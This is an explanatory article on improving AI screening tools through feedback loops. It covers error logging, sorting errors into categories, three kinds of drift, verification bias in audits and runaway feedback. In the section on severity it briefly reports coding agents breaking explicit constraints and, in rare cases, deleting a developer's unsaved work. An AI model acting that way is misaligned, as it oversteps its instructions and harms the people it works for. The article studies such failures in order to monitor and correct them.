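# Feedback loops for improving AI screening tools and reviewer guidance: error logging, drift and monitoring

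## What is an AI screening tool, and what does a feedback loop change in it?

An AI screening tool checks incoming items against a standard and flags some for people to review. The items may be manuscripts sent to a journal, posts on a social platform, research abstracts, or texts from another AI system. The tool is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The organisation adds a written instruction (the prompt), some fixed rules, and a cut-off that determines when an item is flagged. Research papers often call this kind of tool a judge, a checker or a classifier.

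The tool makes a mistake when it flags an acceptable item (a false flag) or passes an item that breaches the standard (a miss). A feedback loop is a routine for collecting these mistakes and using the ones that recur to improve the tool. Teams usually change the text and settings around the model rather than the model itself, since many can only access the model through another company's service. They often also change the reviewer guidance, which is the written instructions and examples that people use to decide whether an item actually breaches the standard. A loop can therefore change both the tool and the human decisions used to judge the tool, which causes much of the difficulty of running one.

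### The parts of a tool, and one item's path through them

*TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a free browser extension whose parts are unusually easy to see. It helps researchers who are writing a systematic review, which gathers and weighs the published research on one question. The database search for such a review can return thousands of records, nearly all of them irrelevant, and someone has to read the titles and abstracts to find the few worth reading in full. A flag here means that a person should read the record. A relevant record therefore corresponds to an item in breach, and a miss is a relevant study left out of the review.

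Before an abstract reaches the model, a hard rule may remove it from automatic screening. A hard rule is a fixed condition that ordinary software can check, such as length. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, found that abstracts of under 20 words gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, too little information, and recommended a minimum length or a manual check for such records.

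A longer abstract goes to the model with the prompt. In the browser extension, the prompt contains the review's eligibility criteria and an instruction to include a record when in doubt. The model returns a probability that the record belongs in the review, a list of reasons, and the passages that support them. A threshold then turns the probability into a verdict. The user sets the threshold with a slider that previews how many records would fall on each side. With the same model, prompt and abstract, a record with a probability of 0.62 is included at a threshold of 0.5 and excluded at 0.7.

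Routing determines who sees the item next. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening in software engineering, recommends automating only the unanimous decisions, sending every disagreement to a person, and having people check a sample of the unanimous cases. The reviewer then reads the abstract, with the probability and the highlighted passages on the screen, and confirms the verdict or reverses it (an override). When reviewers using the extension exclude a paper after reading it in full, they select the highest reason that applies from a ranked list. Kataoka and colleagues adopted this guidance to reduce disagreement between reviewers.

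The prompt can greatly affect how well a screening tool works. Vector Institute's *Leveraging Large Language Models for More Efficient Systematic Reviews in Medicine* (2025) compared a basic prompt with a more developed one on abstracts from ten reviews. With the developed prompt, sensitivity, the share of relevant records that the tool kept, rose from 49.0% to 97.7%, while specificity, the share of irrelevant records that it dropped, fell from 97.9% to 85.2%. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on several openly available models and four medical reviews. Sensitivity averaged 83.6%, give or take 17 points, and specificity averaged 36.6%, give or take nearly 24, though some of that variation comes from the models and reviews rather than the wording.

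Newer models seem to improve screening less than one might expect. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) compared eight new models with seven older ones. Agreement with the human decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.347 to 0.365, and it varied more between reviews than between models. Rewriting unclear criteria also helped only modestly, which is hard to reconcile with the large gain in the Vector Institute figures. Perhaps that gain comes from replacing a bare prompt with a decent one, and later refinements add less. This is a guess, because the two studies covered different fields and used different measures.

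### Two uses

Springer Nature, a large academic publisher, announced a tool for editorial checks in *Authors, editors and peer reviewers supported with launch of new AI tool* (2025). The tool covers 14 checks on a manuscript before peer review, including data availability statements, human and animal ethics, clinical trials and misuse threats. The publisher was then testing it on more than 100 open-access journals, with a human expert double-checking the results each time before a final decision. Hudson Reuss (2025), in *Harnessing AI to power research integrity*, adds that the tool is part of the publisher's submission platform and that editors on those journals were helping to test it. The threshold and routing are clearer for a separate tool that checks for irrelevant references. According to Information Today Europe's *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature's growing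 portfolio* (2025), a manuscript with a number of irrelevant references goes to the publisher's integrity staff, who check it by hand and decide whether it should be withdrawn.

*Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process* (2026) reports that editors used the publisher's Editor Evaluation tool on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025. It is unclear whether this is the tool with the 14 checks, or whether either tool contains a language model. These announcements are good evidence that a publisher arranges its work this way, but they don't show how well the arrangement works, because none of them includes a rate of false flags or misses.

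Two tools with the same purpose may also look for different things. Frontiers, another publisher, ran three detectors for paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers) on more than 37,000 submissions. *Mind the detection gap* (2026), a briefing ahead of the full report, gives flag rates from roughly 10% to 27%. Together, the tools flagged 8,649 submissions, but all three flagged only 396 of them. If only their thresholds differed, the other two tools would also have flagged most of the submissions that the most selective tool flagged. Frontiers found that one tool relied more on information about authors and others more on content or references.

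Error rates are available for abstract screening. Homiar and colleagues tested an AI tool on a living systematic review, one that its team keeps updating, of drug treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that often comes with depression. They refined their prompts on 1,045 records over three months, in batches of 50, and then tested them on the remaining 11,939 records and on two later updates of the review. The tool kept every study that ended up in the review. Of the records that people had kept for full reading, it kept 91% in the original set, 100% in the first update and 58% in the second.

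That 58% is mostly not a cause for concern. The tool dropped five of the 12 records that people had kept in the second update, but the reviewers later rejected all five after reading the full papers. The 100% is weak evidence of good performance, since the two updates together contained only three studies that made it into the review. A tool's sensitivity depends on which human decision counts as the truth, so a team has to choose that decision before it can call anything an error.

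### The loop in five steps

The work on the anhedonia prompts was already a small feedback loop. One question in the prompt asked the model whether an abstract did not report a study of people with depression. By the final version it had gained the words "including chronic depression". A team running a tool month after month does the same kind of thing on live items, in roughly this order:

1. Reviewers decide on the flagged items and on a sample of the passed ones. They need the passed ones because a miss never turns up in the flagged pile.
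2. The team logs each mistake with the item, the tool's verdict, the reviewer's decision, and the versions of the model and prompt that were running.
3. Someone sorts the log into error categories, groups of mistakes that share a pattern or a cause.
4. The team picks a category and revises the prompt, a rule or the reviewer guidance.
5. It tests the revision on stored cases, releases it if the results hold up, and starts again.

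The fourth step involves choosing among several possible changes. Suppose a journal's tool keeps flagging theoretical papers for lacking a data availability statement, and reviewers keep overriding it. The team could add a sentence to the prompt about papers without data, or write a hard rule that skips the check when the author has ticked "no data" on the submission form. But if the overrides show that half the reviewers demand a statement from every paper and the other half do not, the reviewer guidance needs revising rather than the prompt.

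OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) is an early public description of such a loop, though the model it used is now outdated. Policy experts wrote a content policy and used it to label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts reviewed the disagreements, asked the model for the reasoning behind its labels, looked for ambiguity in the policy and clarified the text, repeating the process until they were satisfied. OpenAI claimed that this cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. It also found the method less effective than experienced moderators but better than lightly trained ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. OpenAI has since released a model for policy-based moderation, and its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to use it.

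In 2023 the experts revised the policy itself, the statement of what counts as a breach. When a model and an expert disagree and the policy turns out to be vague, rewriting it is often right. But a disagreement can then disappear because the new wording is closer to the model's judgement. Counting the remaining disagreements would not show whether this had happened or the tool had improved.

Newer work automates parts of the loop. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one component decides when to revise the prompt, for instance when recent errors pass a set limit. Other components choose the revision method and the logged cases to learn from, and the last one proposes a new prompt. The researchers tested the system on streams of 500 turns from shop-assistant conversations, shifting the mix of cases. Repeated revision could restore a judge's agreement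 with human ratings after the shift, but no single revision method or schedule was best everywhere. The human ratings came with the dataset, and Kleinkop and colleagues point out that real feedback is sparser, later and noisier.

### The measures, on an invented example

A hypothetical organisation screens 10,000 items a month, of which 300 are in breach. The tool flags 270 of those 300, along with 485 acceptable items.

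| | In breach | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 485 | 755 |
| Passed | 30 | 9,215 | 9,245 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of items in breach that the tool flags, 270 / 300 = 90%. It misses the other 30. Specificity is the share of acceptable items that it passes, 9,215 / 9,700 = 95%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in breach, 270 / 755, or about 36%.

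Nearly two of every three items that reach a reviewer are false flags, even though the tool catches 90% of breaches and correctly passes 95% of acceptable items. Acceptable items outnumber breaches by more than 32 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than the breaches do. With real tools, the share of false flags can be much larger. Kataoka and colleagues tested their extension on five sets of abstracts in which 0.5% to 2.0% of the records were relevant. It found 94% to 100% of the relevant records, but only 2% to 15% of the records it flagged were relevant.

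No real team has the table's column totals. Reviewers who see only the flagged items can count 270 and 485 and calculate precision, but they cannot compute sensitivity because they do not see the 30 misses. An audit sample drawn at known rates from both flagged and passed items lets them estimate it.

Plain agreement is a poor summary when breaches are rare. This tool's verdict is right on 9,485 items, or 94.85%. A tool that passed everything would be right on 97% and catch nothing, which is why *Beyond Accuracy* recommends reporting such a do-nothing baseline. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

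kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side says "breach". The tool flags 7.55% of items and 3% are in breach, so unrelated verdicts would agree 0.0755 × 0.03 + 0.9245 × 0.97 = 89.9% of the time. Kappa is then (0.9485 − 0.899) / (1 − 0.899), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The do-nothing tool scores 0. Screening studies such as *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* use kappa alongside accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. The same formula works for two human reviewers. Kappa changes with how common breaches are, so a kappa from one stream of items is a poor guide to the kappa for another.

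### Three kinds of drift

Next month's figures may differ from these for quite different reasons.

Behaviour drift is a change in the verdicts a tool gives on the same items. It can happen when the company behind the model replaces it or when someone edits the prompt. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, swapped one version of Google's Gemini model for another and found that scores for the same items became more lenient by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive models from two families as judges and found a robust gain from only one upgrade, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a better one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that some items trade places in the ranking when the judge changes, and that no single adjustment to all scores restores the original order. A deliberate fix also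 causes behaviour drift, which the team wants on the items it meant to fix but may not want on others.

With input drift, the incoming items change while the tool stays the same. Suppose the breaches in the invented example fall from 300 a month to 100, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The tool now flags 90 items in breach and 495 acceptable ones, so its precision drops from 36% to 15%. Reviewers would think the tool had got worse, though it would treat any given item exactly as before.

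Standard drift is a change in what reviewers count as a breach, whether or not anyone decided on it. Suppose reviewers at a journal treat "data available on request" as a breach in January. By June most of them accept it, perhaps because they have seen it so often, though the guidance hasn't changed. The tool still flags the phrase, so the log fills up with false flags that would have been correct in January.

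Real cases can mix these. Homiar and colleagues warn of "scope drift" in living reviews, which includes changes in the vocabulary for eligible research (input drift) and changes in its focus (a new standard).

"Judge drift" has two meanings in the research literature. Li uses the term for a judge whose own scoring changes, through an unannounced new version or an edited prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues use it for a fixed judge that loses agreement with people because the items it receives or the policy has changed. A method that detects one kind of drift can miss the other. Li's detector has the judge regularly rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with frozen human labels. If only the incoming items have changed, the judge's scores on the anchors will stay the same, however badly it scores the new items.

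## How are errors logged and grouped into recurring categories?

An override shows only that a reviewer and the tool disagreed about one item. To learn from a few hundred overrides, a team also needs to know the tool's input, the reasons for both decisions, and how each item reached a reviewer. The software has to save these details when the override happens, because people can rarely reconstruct them a month later.

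### What goes into a log entry

| Field | What the team cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| The item, exactly as the tool received it | Rerun the case, or check whether the tool had the information it needed |
| The tool's verdict, with its probability and the threshold | Tell a borderline mistake from a confident one |
| The tool's stated reason | See which passage or instruction the mistake may have turned on |
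| The reviewer's verdict and reason | Tell a mistake by the tool from an unusually strict or lenient reviewer |
| The route to review (flag, random sample or complaint) | Turn counts into rates |
| The versions of the model, prompt and rules | Tell whether a mistake came before or after the last fix |
| The version of the reviewer guidance | Tell a wrong verdict from one that was right under the old guidance |

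It is better to log a copy of the item than a link, since the author may upload a new version, and the software may have cut the old one short before the model read it. Incomplete logs can make an error hard to explain. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 logged sessions with AI agents that write and edit software for a developer. They extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer visibly corrected the agent. In about 27% of these episodes, the log showed the failure but not its cause. This rose to nearly 50% for faulty code, because the explanation often depended on the state of the project, which the log left out.

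The tool's stated reason is worth storing because a verdict alone gives little information for categorizing the error. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) built an automatic system for sorting model failures. They chose tasks whose answers included some explanation and left out many classification tasks that lacked it. But the stated reason is also generated text, and it can sway the person who reads it.

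In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, evaluated its projects. One of the researchers then audited the labels. As a rule, the auditor judged each passage only against the written definition, and used the model's reason only to find the relevant lines and classify the mistake. The team still warns that reading the reason may have biased the auditor towards the model's view. A screening team could go further and hide the reason until the reviewer has entered a verdict.

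### From notes to categories

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, describe error analysis, a method from qualitative social research that they teach to engineers and product managers. A subject expert reads individual cases and writes a free-form note on what went wrong in each. At a journal, the notes might be "pure maths, no data to share", "statement is in the supplement" and "theory paper, flagged anyway". The expert then groups similar notes, putting the maths and theory papers together, and counts the cases in each group. The expert keeps reading until new cases stop revealing new kinds of failure, a point social researchers call saturation.

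The notes come before any checklist because reviewers checking for known problems can overlook new ones, according to hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a later edition of the same guidance. The 2025 edition recommended reviewing at least 100 cases. The later edition recommends reviewing at least 30 by hand, after which an AI agent may search a pool of roughly 100 for similar failures while the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar call their guidance "sharp opinions", and 100 is a rule of thumb.

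A failure that occurs in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a random 100, and a 74% chance of being absent from a random 30. Reading to saturation therefore finds the common failures, but a team worried about a rare one has to search for it specifically. Dunivin and colleagues' hand-labelled development set contained few emails that debated whether a criterion should count at all, and they treated these as edge cases. In the full set of more than 3,000 emails, such passages accounted for a substantial part of the model's false flags.

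Two people who read the same errors may also group them quite differently. For *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models repair broken document files, two people labelled 168 faults without a shared list of categories. One used 22 labels and the other 120. After synonyms were merged into 18 categories, their kappa was only 0.34. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), pairs of raters sorted errors in 480 answers about Vietnamese law into nine ready-made categories and reached a kappa of 0.72. The material was different, so the ready-made list may not explain the whole gap, but two people are unlikely to agree closely when one uses more than five times as many labels as the other.

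Husain and Shankar prefer to put a single expert in charge. This avoids the disagreement, but nobody else has tried to apply the expert's categories. Tang and colleagues had two researchers separately label 100 episodes in their own words, reconcile the labels into one list of definitions, and revise the list over two further rounds until it needed no more changes. A small team could have its expert draft the definitions and a colleague apply them to the same errors, which would quickly show which definitions are vague.

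Some log entries turn out not to be errors. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), a judge model gave low scores to 81 of 1,500 outputs from a system that predicts repairs for claims. Manual review showed that a substantial fraction were acceptable answers with different wording or level of detail. The real errors were of several kinds, with none dominant, so even a careful analysis may not find a large category to fix.

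### The same symptom can have different causes

"Flagged for a missing data availability statement" is a symptom. At least six different causes could produce that false flag:

| Cause | How the false flag arose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | The prompt leaves out papers that have no data | Reword the prompt |
| Wrong rule | A hard rule looks for the heading "Data availability", but this journal uses "Data access" | Correct the rule |
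| Missing context | The statement is in a supplementary file that the tool never receives | Send the tool the file |
| Gap in the guidance | Nobody has decided whether "available on request" is enough | Decide, and write it down |
| Model error | The statement is there and the prompt is clear, but the model overlooked it | Add an example, try another model, or tolerate the error |
| Contestable case | The authors share part of their data, and experienced editors still disagree after discussing it | Perhaps none, beyond sending such cases to a person |

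Causes are harder to agree on than symptoms. In a sample of 100 episodes, Tang and colleagues' two researchers agreed on symptom labels 79% of the time and on cause labels 65% of the time. The symptom sometimes indicates the cause. When an agent broke an explicit constraint, the cause was failure to follow a clear instruction in about 74% of episodes. When an agent misread what the developer wanted, the cause was a gap in the developer's request in 44% of episodes, so a team that treated every misreading as a fault in the model would often fix the wrong thing.

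hamel.dev recommends leaving causes alone until the team has decided which problems matter, partly because people write better notes when they aren't also trying to diagnose. That seems right for screening too, as long as the log holds enough to diagnose from later. A few cheap experiments then separate many of the causes. If the flag disappears when someone adds the supplementary file, the tool lacked context. If it disappears when someone switches off a hard rule, the rule was at fault. If the verdict changes from run to run on identical input, the model is unreliable on that item. And if two fresh reviewers, who haven't seen the tool's verdict, disagree with each other, it is too early to touch the prompt.

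The audit by Dunivin and colleagues is the closest published case to a screening tool. They checked 60 flagged passages for each of six labels, and the share of false flags ranged from 8% to just over half. For the label about mentors, nearly all the mistakes came from ignoring the definition, for instance by flagging an email that merely mentioned a mentor. For the label about following policy, the more common mistake was to flag people who were arguing over whether a rule existed. A moderation tool makes the same kind of mistake when it flags a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. The audit also led the researchers to tighten their own coding rules and correct some of the labels they had treated as true. Because it covered only flagged passages, it could not find passages that should have been flagged but weren't.

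The contestable cases are the hardest to measure. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to estimate how much of a model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. They used four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said, and had two graduate students label a small sample from the same instructions as the model. If people depart from the reference labels on a share *h* of items and the model on a share *m*, the method assigns this much of the model's error to the task:

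task share = *h* × *m* / (*h* + *m*)

The remaining errors are attributed to the model. The method does this separately for labels one step off on the scale and labels further off. By this measure, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 reduced the errors attributed to the model but changed the share attributed to the task by less than 1%. Better prompts also barely changed the task's share.

Part of that stability comes from the formula. If people err on 20% of items and a better model lowers the model error rate from 40% to 30%, the task's share falls only from 13.3% to 12%, whatever the real reason for the improvement. The formula also doesn't account for whether the people and the model made errors on the same items. Having fresh reviewers judge the disputed items is a more direct check.

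*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) supports the general idea, since models performed worse on features that human coders disagreed about, though a correlation of 0.61 across six features is weak evidence. Xu and colleagues' suggested remedies may be more useful than their percentages. They recommend examples near the boundary when mistakes fall between neighbouring grades, and a clearer definition when the mistakes are further off.

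### Sixty errors, sorted and weighed

Suppose a publisher's tool screens manuscripts for a month. Reviewers check every flagged manuscript and a random fifth of those that passed, and log 60 errors. The team sorts 53 of the errors into four categories and leaves out the seven that fit none of them.

| Category | Logged | Exposed items | Rate | Estimated errors in the month | Severity | Weighted total |
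|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical paper flagged for lacking a data statement | 24 | 300 | 8% | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Data statement in the supplement, flagged as missing | 15 | 60 | 25% | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Ethics approval in another language, flagged as missing | 10 | 200 | 5% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Clinical trial registered too late, passed | 4 | 40 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 200 |

An item is exposed if the mistake could have occurred on it and a reviewer would have seen it. For the false flags, every manuscript of the relevant kind is exposed. For the late registrations, the exposed items are the 40 trial reports in the sample of passed manuscripts, out of 200 that the tool passed. The error log doesn't contain these figures, so someone has to count the theoretical papers and trial reports among all submissions, perhaps from the form that authors fill in.

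Theoretical papers account for the most errors, but the error rate is highest for statements in supplements. The tool gets a quarter of these wrong, and the count will grow if more authors put their statements there. Late registrations are the smallest category in the log, with four misses, but the sample covered only one in five passed manuscripts, so the total for the month is probably about 20. These misses are also much more serious than false flags. A false flag takes a reviewer a few minutes, whereas authors who register a trial late may have changed what they set out to measure after seeing the results. With a severity weight of 10, late registrations rank far ahead of the other categories. They would rank first at any weight above 1.2, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than one that depended on whether someone had chosen 3 or 4.

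hamel.dev discourages complicated weighted scores and suggests a simpler split, between failures that should block a release and failures the team can tolerate. Either way, people should assign the severity. In the study of coding agents, GPT-5.4 matched the researchers' agreed labels for severity only 64% of the time, its worst result on any question. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting a developer's unsaved work, and a ranking by count would have buried them.

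### When is a category more than chance?

Four errors in 40 items give only an imprecise estimate of the error rate. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from about 4% to 23%. For live monitoring, hamel.dev recommends investigating when the lower end of the interval rises above the team's threshold. A publisher that tolerates late registrations in at most 2% of passed trials would therefore investigate these four errors.

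Small clusters are easier to misread. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of all manuscripts, and someone notices three false flags among 60 papers from one field. The expected number is 0.6, and chance alone would produce three or more only about 2% of the time. But the reviewer could have noticed a cluster in any field, country or article type. Across 20 separate groups of 60 papers, chance would produce at least one such cluster more than a third of the time. The team can correct for this by writing down the category's definition and counting again in next month's manuscripts. The 2% figure then applies because the team chose the group before counting.

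That calculation assumes errors occur independently, but they often don't. In the coding logs, after a session with a visible failure, the next session in the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Ten false flags from one special issue, whose authors all used the same template, are closer to one observation than to ten. Recording the source of each item lets a team count distinct sources as well as errors.

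A single serious miss is enough reason to act. Waiting for a pattern makes sense for minor mistakes, where an unnecessary fix could do more harm than the error.

### Letting a model sort the log

Reading every entry by hand becomes impractical somewhere in the thousands. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' system uses a model to analyse each failure, identify the first major mistake and give it a short label. The model then builds categories from batches of labels, revising them with each batch, and assigns every failure to one category. The system produced 17 broad categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models.

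Such sorting can differ widely from human judgement. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) compared machine explanations with human notes on 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets. The strongest models explained about two thirds of the problems correctly. GPT-4o's results ranged from 94% on turning requests into structured commands to 19% on questions from lifestyle forums. The paper also compared how machines and humans grouped the errors, on a scale where 1 is an identical grouping and 0 is chance. GPT-4o scored about 0.14 on the real errors and 0.73 on synthetic ones, which were rewordings of a known list of problems. The low score is partly because the same errors can reasonably be grouped in many ways, and newer models may do better. Still, a sorter that does well on synthetic errors may do much worse on a real log.

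Some of the mistakes would matter a great deal in a screening loop. In one case, a biomedical question had two valid readings, and both models whose explanations the researchers show attributed the error to the answer because it lacked the expected term. A model that sorted screening errors this way would misclassify gaps in the guidance and contestable cases as faults of the tool, and the team would then edit the prompt. Models can also report errors where there are none. Tang and colleagues discarded 46% of the episodes that their first pass extracted. One reason, found in a manual check, was that the model had reported behaviour it classed as wrong although the developer had never objected.

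Another risk is that a model merges errors that need different fixes. In an example from hamel.dev, a model puts "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" into one category of login issues. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that models often detected a real problem but assigned it to the wrong category.

Automated labelling works better once people have settled the definitions. Given a finished list of categories, GPT-5.4 matched the researchers' agreed labels on 84% of symptoms and 72% of causes. For *TeXFix-Bench*, even rule-based software reproduced one person's categories with a kappa of 0.64. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), five models proposed labels and were told to name failures without looking deeply into causes, and people helped build the final categories. In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026), which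 sorted 123 software bugs, two people reviewed every label the models produced.

People can realistically check every label in a log of that size. With a larger log, they can define the categories, let the model assign the entries, and read a random sample from each category along with everything the model couldn't place. The log should also record which model sorted the entries, because a new version can make a category seem to grow or shrink even if the tool's mistakes haven't changed.

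## Which errors never reach the log?

A mistake enters the log only if a person looks at the item and disagrees with the tool. If reviewers at the invented organisation check only the 755 items the tool flags each month, they will log 485 false flags and none of the 30 misses.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy settles whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above some level, such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancer in men below that level. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positives makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The invented tool is an extreme case. Among the 755 items that people have checked, it flagged every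 breach and every acceptable item, so its calculated sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%.

Those two figures are clearly implausible, but researchers often overlook milder verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies.

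The bias also tends to make the tool more lenient over time, because the team sees the false flags that would justify loosening it but not the misses that would justify tightening it. Suppose the team makes one fix a month, and each fix removes a tenth of the remaining false flags but also loses 3% of the breaches that the tool still catches. After the first fix, the tool misses about eight more breaches a month, which nobody sees. After six fixes, sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 75%, while precision has risen from 36% to 47% and reviewers have about a third fewer flags to read. The team would reasonably conclude that the fixes were working. Some fixes, such as correcting a hard rule that looks for the wrong heading, do remove only false flags, but a team that sees only flagged items can't tell them from fixes that also lose breaches.

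The number of flags is also a weak sign that the tool is missing more breaches. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 75% and nothing else changes, monthly flags drop only from 755 to 710, and none of the 45 extra misses reaches the log. A month with 250 breaches instead of 300 would produce almost the same drop even if the tool worked as well as before.

### The cost of looking

To count misses, someone has to read items that the tool passed. This is slow, because only about 0.3% of those items are misses. Reading 300 of them at random takes 25 hours at five minutes an item. A reviewer who does this will find one miss on average, and 38% of the time will find none.

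Even when an audit finds no misses, many may remain. If a share *p* of the passed items are misses, the chance that *n* random items contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of finding none is roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). For 300 items this is 1%, or about 92 of the 9,245 passed items. The tool would then be catching 270 of 362 breaches, a sensitivity of about 75%, so a month of audits with no misses cannot rule out the decline described above. More generally, a team that reads one passed item in *k* and finds no misses could still have about 3*k* of them.

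The team can get more out of the same hours by reading more of the items where misses are likely. A stratified sample divides the items into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Here the team uses the tool's own probability to separate the passed items that came close to the threshold from the rest:

| Group | Items | Reviewed | Weight | Breaches found | Estimated breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
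| Flagged | 755 | 755 | 1 | 270 | 270 |
| Passed, near the threshold | 745 | 149 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Passed, well below it | 8,500 | 170 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The weight is one divided by the sampling probability, or the number of items that each reviewed item represents. Reviewers read one in five of the items near the threshold, so each miss they find there counts as five. The weighted estimate is 290 breaches, of which the tool flagged 270, a sensitivity of 93%. Without the weights, four misses among 319 passed items would give an estimate of about 116 misses in the month and a sensitivity of 70%. Both figures would be badly wrong because the team deliberately looked where misses were common.

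The true sensitivity is still 90%, because the large group contains ten more misses. The sample had less than a one-in-five chance of catching any of them. If it had caught one, that miss would have counted as 50, and the estimated sensitivity would have dropped to 79%. Counting the misses that the tool passes with great confidence takes a lot of checking, however the team draws its sample.

A second tool can help define the groups. Frontiers' three paper-mill detectors mostly flagged different submissions, so a submission that one tool passes and another flags is a good candidate for heavier sampling. Items that a hard rule excludes from the model, such as very short abstracts, need their own group because the tool never classifies them.

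Weighting works only if the team knows the sampling probabilities and none of them is zero. Medical researchers often have to estimate these probabilities afterwards. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, resample the patients who received the definitive test according to how likely each was to receive it. Their method assumes that this likelihood depends only on information in the record, which is false if a doctor orders a biopsy on a hunch. A screening team can know the probabilities exactly by drawing the sample with a random number generator, but it has to stop reviewers from swapping ordinary-looking items for suspicious ones.

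Even good weights cannot make up for having only a handful of misses to analyze. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* based its conclusion on simulations of tests with few false negatives (misses). Screening teams usually have few misses to work with too, which is one reason to pool several months of audits.

### Selective labels and runaway feedback

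Computer scientists call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes come from an unrepresentative group that the judges selected. The paper's method, contraction, compares human decision-makers with a predictive model by using differences between those decision-makers. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the problem to older medical work on verification bias.

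Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release, but a screening team can get its missing labels by having reviewers spend time reading the manuscripts that passed. Other fields have to rely on assumptions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from cases on which experts consistently agree, where there is reason to think that the consistency comes from expertise. A screening team that treated every confidently passed item as acceptable would be making a similar assumption about its tool, but without a reason to think that the tool's confidence comes from expertise.

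Updating on one-sided labels can go wrong even when the incoming cases never change. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example that can be pictured as lending. Every applicant would repay, but the model accepts one group, a tenth of applicants, and rejects the rest. The model has one adjustable number, and changing it to raise confidence in one group lowers confidence in the other. If the lender could see everyone's repayments, retraining would set the number to zero and the model would treat the two groups alike. But the lender sees repayments only from the accepted tenth, all of them good, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum. The model then rejects the other nine tenths as firmly as it can, so the lender never gets the repayment data that would correct it.

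A language model with a prompt is far more flexible than this model, so the example shows that this can happen, but not how often. The proposed remedy is still useful in screening. Valdrighi and colleagues assign each unlabelled case a range of probabilities and retrain against the worst case in that range. In experiments on a simulated lending problem, the results were close to those with complete labels. A screening team could apply the same principle by reporting "up to 92 misses" rather than "no misses found" after a clean audit of 300 items.

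Feedback can also distort where people look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a town with one police officer and two areas. An urn contains red balls for one area and black balls for the other. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the area with the higher rate approaches 100%. With equal crime rates, the eventual split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck.

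The urn stores counts of crimes rather than rates. If the officer spends 90% of days in one area and 10% in another with the same crime rate, the urn will record nine times as many crimes in the first. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding 90% of the records from the first area and 10% of those from the second, which leaves equal numbers from each. This resembles the weighting in the audit table, because both count a discovery for less where people look more.

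The assumptions of the urn model fit screening unevenly:

| Assumption in the urn model | Does it hold in screening? |
|---|---|
| People discover problems only where they look | Yes, apart from appeals and complaints |
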